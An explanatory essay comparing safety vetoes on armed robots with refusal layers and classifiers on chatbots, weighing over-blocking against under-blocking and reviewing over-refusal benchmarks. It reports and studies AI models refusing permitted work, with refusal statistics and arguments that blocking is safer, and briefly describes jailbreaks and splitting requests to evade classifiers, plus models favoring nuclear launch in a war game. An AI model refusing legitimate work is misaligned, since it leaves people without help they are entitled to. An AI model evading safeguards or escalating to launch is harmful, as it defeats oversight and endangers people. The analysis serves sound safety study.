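# Over-blocking, under-blocking and the pressure to loosen AI safety vetoes

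## What a safety veto is and the two ways it errs

A safety veto is a component that can stop an AI system's proposed action or answer before it takes effect. Roboticists have designed one for armed robots, where it would hold back a shot, and AI companies run them on chatbots, where they hold back text. For every case that arrives the veto either blocks or allows, so it can go wrong in two ways. A *false veto*, or over-blocking, stops something the veto should have allowed. A *false permit*, or under-blocking, lets through something it should have stopped. (Engineers mostly write "false positive" and "false negative", a positive being a case the software flags as dangerous.)

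The two errors harm different people. A false veto, such as refusing a harmless medical question, harms the person who asked, while a false permit, such as helping someone plan an attack, may harm people who have never used a chatbot. Most vetoes have a *threshold*, the level of estimated risk or uncertainty at which they block. A more cautious threshold produces more false vetoes and fewer false permits, and a looser one does the reverse.

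### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a software conscience for armed robots to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) told the Army that the aim was robots that might behave more humanely than soldiers do under great stress. By 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had a prototype of the software's central part, which they called the ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out.

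A proposed lethal action has to get through four checks.

1. **Identification.** The perception system describes each potential target as a pair (p, λ). Here p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures how certain the system is. The governor compares λ with a threshold τ, which planners fix for each class before the mission. (How they ought to choose it is a separate problem.) If λ falls short of τ the robot may not fire, though it can maneuver for a better look.
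2. **Prohibitions.** The software turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility", and tests them against a list of prohibitions. Some encode the laws of war and apply on every mission. Others encode the *rules of engagement*, a military command's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. One prohibition reads, in effect: target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the action.
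3. **Obligations.** Passing the prohibitions does not yet earn permission to shoot. At least one active obligation, which comes from a human commander, must also call for the attack, for instance an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It then compares the expected harm with a table. For a target of the lowest military importance, on a scale of five, the table tolerates no collateral damage; for the highest it tolerates a lot. The designers made up the values for the demonstration.

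The robot fires only if λ ≥ τ, every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and the expected harm stays within the limit for that target. If any condition fails, a final gate removes the lethal part from the proposed action and the robot continues its mission. The governor reports which constraint failed so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else. Operators can override a block under a two-person rule. The design favors holding fire, so a robot with no orders to attack never attacks.

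Arkin's team ran the prototype only in simulation, using a drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the strike because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects release positions that would damage either building, finds one that spares both, and lets the drone drop a 500-pound bomb, which may still kill the people in the taxi.

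The funeral case closely resembles a real one. In July 2006, American forces in Afghanistan had more than 100 Taliban fighters in view and considered bombing them, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. The forces held off after determining that the group was in a cemetery and probably burying its dead.

Both simulated scenarios begin with a target that the drone has already identified correctly, so they test the logic of the rules but not how often a governor would mistake a farmer for a fighter. The designers said they were assuming that accurate identification, with a usable measure of uncertainty, would eventually become possible even in the confusion of battle. The prohibitions and the proportionality search depend on that assumption because they work only from sensor data. Arkin's later essay for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in UNODA (2017), still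 placed the whole field in the early stages of basic research, with battlefield use "likely a decade or two away".

### The refusal layer

A language model's *refusal layer* does a similar job for text. It consists of refusals the model learns in training and separate filters that run alongside the model.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to refuse requests. Trainers give a model a user's request together with the written safety policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the policy text and train the model to produce the same reasoning from the request alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Next, in reinforcement learning, graders score further answers, and training shifts the model toward the kinds that score well.

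OpenAI's older models learned either to comply or to refuse, which made their behavior brittle. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material, using two different wordings. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister. For GPT-5, the trainers changed the reward to r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe partial answer can still get a substantial reward. When given the neutrally worded request, GPT-5 withheld the figures and pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data.

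Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons, but users still find *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting that get around the training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented a second line of defense that uses *classifiers*, smaller models that score a request or an answer for risk. A score above a threshold triggers a block. The early version scored requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this with a classifier that scores the answer in light of the request, a few words at a time, while the model is still writing.

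Running a good classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, which reuses the main model's internal activations ψ, numbers the model has already computed. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe computes σ(w·ψ + b), a weighted sum of the activations scaled to a value between 0 and 1. In training, the team averages the sum over neighboring tokens so that one odd word cannot get a whole conversation flagged. The second stage combines a probe with a separate, more accurate classifier and examines only what the first stage flags.

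The first stage can be set to flag readily, because a false alarm there uses some computing time and the user never notices. In an earlier version of the two-stage system, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

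After blocking a request, the system can refuse outright or use *fallback*, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. In early data, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. (This is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can hold many requests and Fable's classifiers cover far more topics.) The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

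Anthropic deliberately has Fable's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. At launch, the margin in biology was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost every query on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

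More recently, the refusal layer has come to cover actions as well as answers. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer, with classifiers that check its reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorized. OpenAI applies this monitoring whenever outside users have the model use tools. After a halt in the ChatGPT app, the user may get a request to review the action. For programmers who call the model from their own software, the task stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

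### What the two designs share

The governor and the classifier both act after the system has proposed something and before the proposal takes effect, and they can only stop or divert it. The governor can substitute a less destructive weapon, much as Fable's classifier can substitute a weaker model. Neither can start an attack or write an answer itself. Trained refusals fit this description less well, because the network that declines a request is the same one that would otherwise have answered it.

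The governor applies explicit rules, so after a block an officer can see which one applied. A classifier returns a learned score, which is much harder to interpret. Still, both systems combine written rules with an uncertain score, and someone has to choose a cutoff for each. The governor's rules depend on λ, which comes from perception software that may be as opaque as a classifier. Anthropic's classifiers are trained on examples produced from a written list of rules, which the company calls a constitution.

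A bigger difference between them is scale. An armed robot might face a few engagements on a mission, and officers can review each one afterward. A chatbot's classifiers run on every request. If they blocked 0.05% of a hundred million exchanges, that would be 50,000 blocks, and nobody would read the other 99,950,000 exchanges to find the harmful ones the classifiers missed.

Opponents probe both kinds of veto. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built. In war, fighters who know that a rule protects cemeteries and mosques can gather there, and Pentagon officials quoted by CBS News gave this as their reason for never promising to spare such places.

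### The four outcomes

Comparing what a veto did with what it should have done gives four outcomes. The military false permit in the table comes from Kabul, where an American drone strike killed civilians in August 2021. US officials had said that the strike destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. The Intercept (2021) noted that film of the dead spread quickly because journalists could get to the site, whereas strikes in rural areas often went unexamined. People approved the Kabul strike and no governor was involved, but the error is the same. The military false veto is invented.

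| Outcome | Armed force | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct veto**: blocks what it should block | US forces hold fire on Taliban fighters in a cemetery (2006) | Claude refuses to help produce a chemical weapon |
| **False veto**: blocks what it should allow | A real enemy convoy on an empty road scores just under τ, and the robot holds fire (invented) | Fable 5 hands a question about a routine lab result to a weaker model |
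| **False permit**: allows what it should block | A drone strike in Kabul kills civilians (2021) | o3 gives full details of a pyrotechnic firing circuit because the wording sounds neutral |
| **Correct permit**: allows what it should allow | The governor clears a strike on a convoy, from a position that spares the hospital (simulated) | A chatbot helps a programmer fix a known bug |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. The cemetery decision counts as correct under the rules of engagement, but an officer who took part told NBC News that the team was frustrated when it realized it could not attack, and he or she might well have put the decision one row down. The simulated convoy strike may kill the people in a taxi, and it counts as correct only because the governor's made-up table tolerates low collateral damage for a target of that importance. Under a stricter table, the same strike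 would be a false permit. A fireworks technician could have sent o3 the circuit question for good reasons. So someone has to write down what a veto should have done before anyone can count its errors, and people whom the decision affects differently will write down different things.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Testing a client's defenses by trying to break in counts as high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it, although security professionals do it every day. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the criminal one only in who is doing the work and under what authorization, which a classifier cannot reliably determine from the text. Ordinary debugging is supposed to pass, but when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after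 a suspension, it acknowledged that a new classifier was flagging harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company treats blocked debugging as an error to fix and blocked security testing as policy for now, though in both cases someone with a legitimate request loses the stronger model's help.

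## Pricing a false veto against a false permit

The harm from a false veto depends on what the person was trying to do. A programmer whom Fable 5 hands over to a weaker model may lose ten minutes, while a security team trying to shut an intruder out of a hospital's network may lose control of the network. The harm from false permits varies at least as widely, so anyone setting a veto has to roughly estimate the harm from both errors before arguing about how strict it should be. They need these estimates to work out the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse one false permit is than one false veto.

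### Listing the costs

An error costs the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the veto had decided correctly. If a patient whom a chatbot turns away finds the same answer on a hospital's website, the refusal cost a minute or two. If a chatbot tells a criminal something that any library book explains, it added little to the danger. Most errors of either kind come to nothing much, so each possible harm should count in proportion to its likelihood:

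expected cost of an error = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Each h is a harm the error could cause, and the p beside it is the chance that it does.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one in a million requests that a biology filter wrongly permits contributes to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each false permit then causes 0.01 expected deaths. Suppose also that one in 100,000 medical questions it wrongly refuses ends in a death that an answer would have prevented, so each false veto causes 0.00001 expected deaths. A false permit is then 1,000 times as harmful as a false veto. But if the chance of contributing to an attack is one in a billion, the two are equally harmful. Such attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate that chance well, so two careful people can reach ratios that differ by a factor of a thousand. They at least know what they disagree about, which people arguing over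 whether a filter is "too strict" often don't know.

The main costs look like this.

| Error | What it can cost | Who bears it | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon, false veto** | Troops die whom the shot would have protected; a target escapes and attacks later; a defense fails | The force itself and the people it defends | A line in a report, if anyone connects the loss with the veto |
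| **Weapon, false permit** | Civilians or friendly forces die; courts or allies hold someone responsible; the conflict escalates | Mostly people with no say in the mission | Bodies and wreckage, sometimes film |
| **Chatbot, false veto** | A patient goes without an answer; a defender cannot fix a flaw in time; a customer leaves | The user and those who depend on the user, then the company | A log entry, sometimes a complaint |
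| **Chatbot, false permit** | An attacker gets help; a vulnerable user gets encouragement to self-harm | Strangers, or the user | Usually none until the harm comes to light |

A false permit can also do indirect harm by reducing trust in the system. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were supervising both times, but the automation left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the defense analyst Paul Scharre judges that the resulting loss of trust was even worse than the shootdowns. After the second one, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the Iraq invasion and so lost the protection it was there to provide.

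False vetoes also do indirect harm when people have come to rely on a model. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised this worry at an event in February 2026. He feared that the military would get used to working with a company's model and then find, in an urgent situation, that the company's restrictions prevented its use. A unit that had never had the model would have kept another way to do the job. This harm may well be greatest when a veto rarely blocks anything, because then nobody has much reason to keep a backup.

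### Which errors people see

The decision not to strike a Taliban funeral in 2006 became news through a leaked photograph. Most decisions to hold fire produce no photograph, and if one of the men in that cemetery later killed a soldier, probably no one traced the death back to the decision. Wrongful strikes are easier to see, at least where journalists can reach the scene, as they could in Kabul, but the same mistake in a remote valley might have been recorded as a success.

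Chatbot companies and the public tend to see different errors. A company logs everything its classifiers block and hears from annoyed programmers every day, but it has no list of the harmful answers the classifiers missed. The public is more likely to learn about a harmful answer, because a conversation that helped a killer may come out at a trial. The press doesn't report on a patient who got a refusal, gave up and saw a doctor three months late, and the patient may never know that an answer would have helped.

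This is why the people who build a veto and the people who have to work with it tend to err in different directions. Designers are blamed when their system permits a disaster, but not when a false veto contributes to a lost battle or a missed diagnosis, so they are more comfortable blocking too much. For operators, such as commanders or heads of sales teams, false vetoes mean casualties in their own unit or customers canceling this month. The harm from false permits falls mostly on strangers, perhaps much later, and may never be traced to the operator, which makes a looser veto attractive.

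Liability rules can change these incentives. A defense official, asked who is responsible for an AI system's mistake in a strike, told CBS News that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. That would put legal liability for a false permit on the operator, which should make the operator more careful and the designer less worried. But public blame doesn't always follow legal responsibility, and a company whose model helped kill a family would have trouble convincing its customers or staff that it wasn't responsible.

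These tendencies have exceptions. A commander who expects an investigation after every civilian death may be stricter than the rules of engagement require. AI companies both design and operate their systems, and have both a reputation and revenue to protect. Anthropic knew that its wide safety margin in biology would frustrate paying users. Still, an estimate of harm based on known incidents will reflect any bias in which incidents became known. It is safer to start with the people each error could affect, including those who would never have complained, and ask what would have happened to them.

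### Should doubt always favor blocking?

Arkin's governor holds fire unless every condition for firing is met, and it is tempting to make that the rule for all vetoes: when in doubt, block. There is a good argument for it. Death is permanent, while a missed shot often isn't. The convoy may be on the road again tomorrow, and in the meantime the drone can maneuver for a better look. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or call a pharmacist. Waiting keeps both choices open and usually brings information, so even when the two errors look equally bad it can be worth paying something to wait. (Economists call this option value.)

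But the argument holds only if the opportunity lasts and something useful turns up before it closes. Neither condition is met when a missile is ninety seconds from a city, or when a parent asks a chatbot whether the number of pills a toddler has just swallowed is dangerous. Blocking in these cases is as irreversible as any false permit. Even for the convoy, another chance tomorrow is not certain, and the trucks may have delivered their ammunition by then.

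It is reasonable to hold that killing is worse than failing to save, and the comparison can reflect this by counting each death from a wrongful strike as two, or ten, deaths from a wrongly blocked one. This weighting doesn't favor blocking in every case of doubt unless the weight is so large that one should let a city burn to avoid a tiny risk of killing a bystander. The distinction is also hard to apply to chatbots, because the model neither carries out the attack nor causes the illness, and its answer is at most an indirect cause of either death.

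Designers can also reduce the harm of a false veto by changing what happens after a block. For the parent, a refusal that gives the number of a poison hotline is far better than a bare refusal. A good answer from a weaker model may be nearly as useful as one from the stronger model. When such a substitute exists, the system can block doubtful requests with little harm, but when there is no substitute and no time, the designer has to compare the harm of a false veto with that of a false permit.

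### The missile question

Michael raised the time problem with Anthropic during contract negotiations that later collapsed. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of that rule if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them.

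The two sides disagree about how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, placed the exchange in early December. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. In a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defense official put the meeting in January, described the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile, and paraphrased the reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

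Michael gave two versions of Anthropic's answer in early March. Speaking to Pirate Wires (2026), he described a barrage with 90 seconds to respond and said Anthropic had answered that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He added that twenty people in the room could confirm it. In podcast remarks from the same week, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he did not mention the phone call and gave Anthropic's answer as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that."

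Anthropic calls the phone-call story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defense and similar uses. Anthropic later wrote that no private company, including itself, should take part in operational decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of approving interceptions by telephone.

Everyone agrees that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defense, at least in some form, but they dispute whether it required a call. If the contract drafts read as Anthropic says, they show what its terms would have been, but not what Amodei said in the room. Someone might well say "call us" loosely in a meeting while offering a clean exemption on paper. Neither side is neutral. Anthropic had a reputation to defend, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) notes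 that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival.

If a call really was the condition, Michael was right to reject it, because a system with 90 seconds to act wouldn't fire if it had to wait for permission. His argument about the stakes is also sound, as far as it goes. In the interview reported in WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026), he called an autonomous interception low-risk because it would take place in space, against "something that's trying to get you." A mistaken shot at empty space wastes an interceptor, while a mistaken refusal may lose a city. The cost ratio of a false permit to a false veto is therefore far below 1, and a veto there should hardly ever block.

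However, that result applies only to this case. Michael's other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, but defensive weapons can also hit friendly aircraft, as the Patriot has. If a weapon selects which people on the ground to kill, a false permit can kill a civilian, and the ratio between the harm of a false permit and that of a false veto is very different. So the missile question supports an exception for missile defense, which Anthropic says it offered.

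To get from there to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", Michael also had to argue that nobody could foresee every exception that a department of three million people would need. This is a weakness of any list of exceptions, because each case that nobody thought of stays blocked until somebody negotiates. But some of the unforeseen cases will be ones where the model is dangerous, and permission for everything lawful lets those through automatically, so we can't tell from unpredictability alone which mistake would be worse.

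The two parties to the exception also disagreed about whether its central term meant anything. The Next Web reported that Michael told Amodei, in an email that a court released in mid-2026, that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". The line is certainly blurry. It is unclear, for example, whether destroying a launcher before it fires counts as missile defense. Such a disagreement is likely to make an exception either useless or unlimited.

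The question also assumes that a language model could do the job. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that the technology could not yet handle spatial reasoning or real-time awareness of a battlefield. That was in October 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it may no longer be true. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) raises a second doubt, which has more to do with the task. It argues that AI does best where the available information is all it needs and where mistakes are tolerable. Neither condition holds when trying to hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The analysis concludes that AI belongs in such a defense as a set of modules inside a much larger system.

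That fits what the Pentagon was planning. According to Defense One (2025), the main idea of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, was to tie together radars, sensors and missiles, many of them already in service. Michael described to Pirate Wires an AI that would distinguish a warhead from a decoy and pick a weapon to suit the trajectory. A specialized classifier might do that without any chatbot. If the system mistakes a decoy for the warhead, the interceptor goes after the decoy and the warhead still arrives. A bad shot can then do as much harm as no shot, which Michael leaves out when he compares the two errors.

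The same 90 seconds may include a second decision, whether to strike back, and a false permit there could start a nuclear war. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a war game at King's College London in which many leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favored launching warheads. The Pentagon says a human will remain part of every decision to use nuclear weapons. That would prevent a model from launching weapons on its own, but its classification of the incoming objects would already have shaped what that human believed. An exemption for interception would need to specify whether the same classification may be used in advice on retaliation.

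### Prohibitions without a price

Some people will object to weighing these errors against each other at all, because deliberately attacking civilians is forbidden and giving it a finite weight invites someone to decide that the benefit is worth it. The laws of war support them on deliberate attacks, which no military gain can make lawful. Arkin's governor likewise applies its prohibitions before it weighs anything. Similarly, in OpenAI's training reward for GPT-5, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a severe violation.

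The governor can't observe directly whether someone is a civilian. It can only compare λ, its certainty about the target's class, with the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.95 and the certainty figures are accurate. A robot that fires a thousand times at exactly that level will fire at about fifty people who were not combatants. Raising τ to 0.99 cuts this to about ten. If the penalty for killing a civilian by mistake were infinite, the expected penalty for firing would be infinite for any λ below 1, and the robot could never fire. An army can't accept that, so it has chosen some rate of mistakes, whether or not it writes the number down.

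Defenders of the prohibition can fairly answer that attacking a civilian on purpose is a different wrong from attacking one by mistake. On their view, the prohibition is absolute but covers only deliberate attacks. Planners must also take care to avoid mistakes, and they weigh the harm of false vetoes against that of false permits only when deciding how sure the system has to be that a case falls outside the prohibition.

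The military value of a forbidden attack therefore never counts against blocking it, because vetoing such an attack is not an error. The same point affects how planners may set the threshold τ. If they lowered it for more important targets, instead of fixing it in advance as in Arkin's design, they would be accepting a higher chance of shooting a civilian in order to attack a more valuable combatant. Someone who believes that civilians' lives should not be traded could accept a fixed threshold but reject one that varies with the target's importance.

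Not every ban is absolute in this way. Although no error rate would make it acceptable to attack civilians on purpose, a low enough error rate, with the right oversight, could in principle lead Anthropic to lift its ban on fully autonomous weapons. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic said such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense. It objected that current AI was too unreliable, so that using it this way would put American troops and civilians at risk, and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. The company said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

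## Measuring how often a veto errs

To judge a veto, one needs to know how often it makes each error as well as what the error costs. That takes two rates:

false-veto rate = harmless cases blocked ÷ all harmless cases

false-permit rate = harmful cases allowed ÷ all harmful cases

Either type of error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. A filter can avoid every false permit by blocking everything, or every false veto by blocking nothing.

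### Why false permits are harder to count

A company can estimate its classifiers' false vetoes from its own logs. Reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests and count the harmless ones. If 80 out of 100 were harmless, and the classifier blocked 1,000 requests that week, about 800 of the blocks were false vetoes. Dividing 800 by the week's total requests gives a good estimate of how often the classifier blocks a harmless request, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Trained refusals are harder to count, because they look like ordinary answers in the log and someone has to search for them.

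False permits are hard to find among everything the veto allowed. If one allowed exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing a harmful one. The reviewer may also fail to recognize it, since a dangerous virology question can look routine to anyone but a virologist, and a careful attacker splits a request into innocent-looking parts. A second model can review more exchanges than a person can, but it may well miss the same disguised requests that the classifier missed.

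Reviewers are more likely to find harmful exchanges the veto missed if they concentrate on those that scored just below the blocking threshold. A company can also add its own harmful requests to the traffic and count how many get through, which works as long as real attackers behave as the company expects.

Most published figures come from a simpler method. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts, decide in advance which ones a model should refuse, and count the errors. They know both denominators exactly, but the error rates apply only to those prompts and depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose.

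### Tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test devoted to false vetoes. It contains 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Full refusals fell to 14% when the model ran without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones.

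These questions soon became easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to produce 80,000 prompts by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones.

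That correlation comes from comparing different models from different companies, so it doesn't establish what happens when one company improves one filter, though people often cite it as proof that more safety requires more false vetoes. Cui and colleagues found that newer models generally refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

The labels in such a large set also contain mistakes. In a check against expert labels, the three voting models passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe and threw out 4% of the safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 1,000 prompts are toxic, 16 toxic and 864 safe prompts survive, so 1.8% of the "safe" set is toxic. They call this an upper estimate, because fewer than 10% of their prompts were toxic. At that rate, a set of 80,000 would contain about 1,450 toxic prompts. The benchmark's "hard" subset has only about 1,000 prompts, which they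 selected because several leading models had refused them. Refusal is the correct response to a toxic prompt, so selecting refused prompts will tend to collect the mislabeled ones. Unless someone checks the subset again by hand, some of its apparent false vetoes may be correct.

Selecting prompts that models refuse also directly raises the measured refusal rate. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, keeping a prompt only if at least one model in a pool refused it. Human annotators then checked the 1,100 test prompts. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of them. When Zhang and colleagues ran one fixed group of models on several tests, the average refusal rate was 6.2% on OR-Bench, 12.1% on XSTest and 40.5% on FalseReject. The prompts therefore account for the whole difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal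 in LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect within a single set of prompts. Selecting those nearest to a model's boundary between answering and refusing sharply raised the refusal rates of Llama 2 models that had refused relatively little of the full set.

Selection like this is fine for comparing models or finding faults to fix, but it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will be refused.

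### Counting both errors

Two tests from 2026 measure both kinds of error in biology. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. They ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of answering prompts it should have refused, 3.6%, and the highest rate of refusing prompts it should have answered, 23.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 94.4% of the prompts it should have refused. Most models wrongly refused fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts.

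Claude's false vetoes were mostly on harmless questions about risky topics, such as biosafety, and much less often on general biology. Its false permits also clustered. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety, made up 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. An engineer would need to know both patterns to fix the filter, and an overall error rate would have hidden them.

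The researchers re-ran four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, while its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. One company had therefore greatly reduced its false permits with little apparent increase in false vetoes. Software around the model produced none of Gemini's refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in the second. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. An error rate therefore describes a model as a company serves it on a particular date, and it can go out of date within weeks.

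Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show why a refusal rate by itself ranks models badly. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a moderately dangerous organism, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen. They then scored each of 19 models by

J = share of high-risk versions refused − share of harmless versions refused

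A model gets J = 0 if it refuses either every prompt or none. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of prompts. Each of the three versions makes up a third of the test, so even if Kimi refused every prompt in the two riskier versions, it must have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones, and its J can't be much above 0.15. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

J counts every refusal of a high-risk version as correct, although these prompts describe legitimate research. Someone developing an antidote, for example, may need to design a protein that binds to a toxin. *BioTIER* has the same problem. Of its 398 "should refuse" prompts, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about. If a model refuses to answer one of these for a verified virologist, the benchmark counts the veto as correct, even though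 it is a false veto for the virologist.

### Two military tests that seem to disagree

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models to the military, published a test of false vetoes in March 2026. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions. The questions had to be realistic, common among soldiers, and likely to make a model refuse.

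The team gave the prompts to 31 public models and 3 military ones. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model decided whether the response was a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject), an admission that the model lacked the information, or an answer after all. The team counted blank responses separately because they probably came from filters around the model, which a military customer could have removed more easily.

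Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the questions outright, the most of any model. Among the public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. EdgeRunner's 20B model refused 96.7%, almost the same share as the OpenAI model it was based on, so training on military material had barely changed the refusal rate.

The result depends on which categories are counted. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the questions, but it failed to answer more than half when deflections, blanks and missing information are included. Settings also matter, as Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% with step-by-step reasoning off and 16.6% with it on.

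The company has a stake in these results. The study ends by arguing that armed forces need models trained without such refusals from the start, partly because removing them from a finished model made it worse at other tasks. EdgeRunner did publish an unflattering figure for its own product, but that figure supports the same argument. It released only one of its three question sets, and that one was machine-written, so outsiders can't check whether each of the veterans' questions deserved an answer. More importantly, the test counts only false vetoes because it contains nothing that a model ought to refuse. A model could score 100% even if it would help plan a massacre.

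Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *ARMOR 2025*, presented in May 2026. Their team at Virginia Tech, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, declining 9 questions, or 1.7%.

Some models took both tests. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the 519. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions and 1.3% of the 519, so the model that refused more often on one test refused less often on the other.

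The questions explain most of this. EdgeRunner's veterans were looking for requests that would trigger a refusal. They asked operational questions and wanted usable answers, which companies train models to be careful about giving. Johns and colleagues reviewed their own questions by hand to keep violence out, so that a refusal would be less likely to come from a filter reacting to a word. One of their questions asks which of three statements gives the rule limiting an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. Another asks how quickly an ethics official must respond to a query about an officer's financial disclosure. A model can choose an answer to either question without helping anyone do anything.

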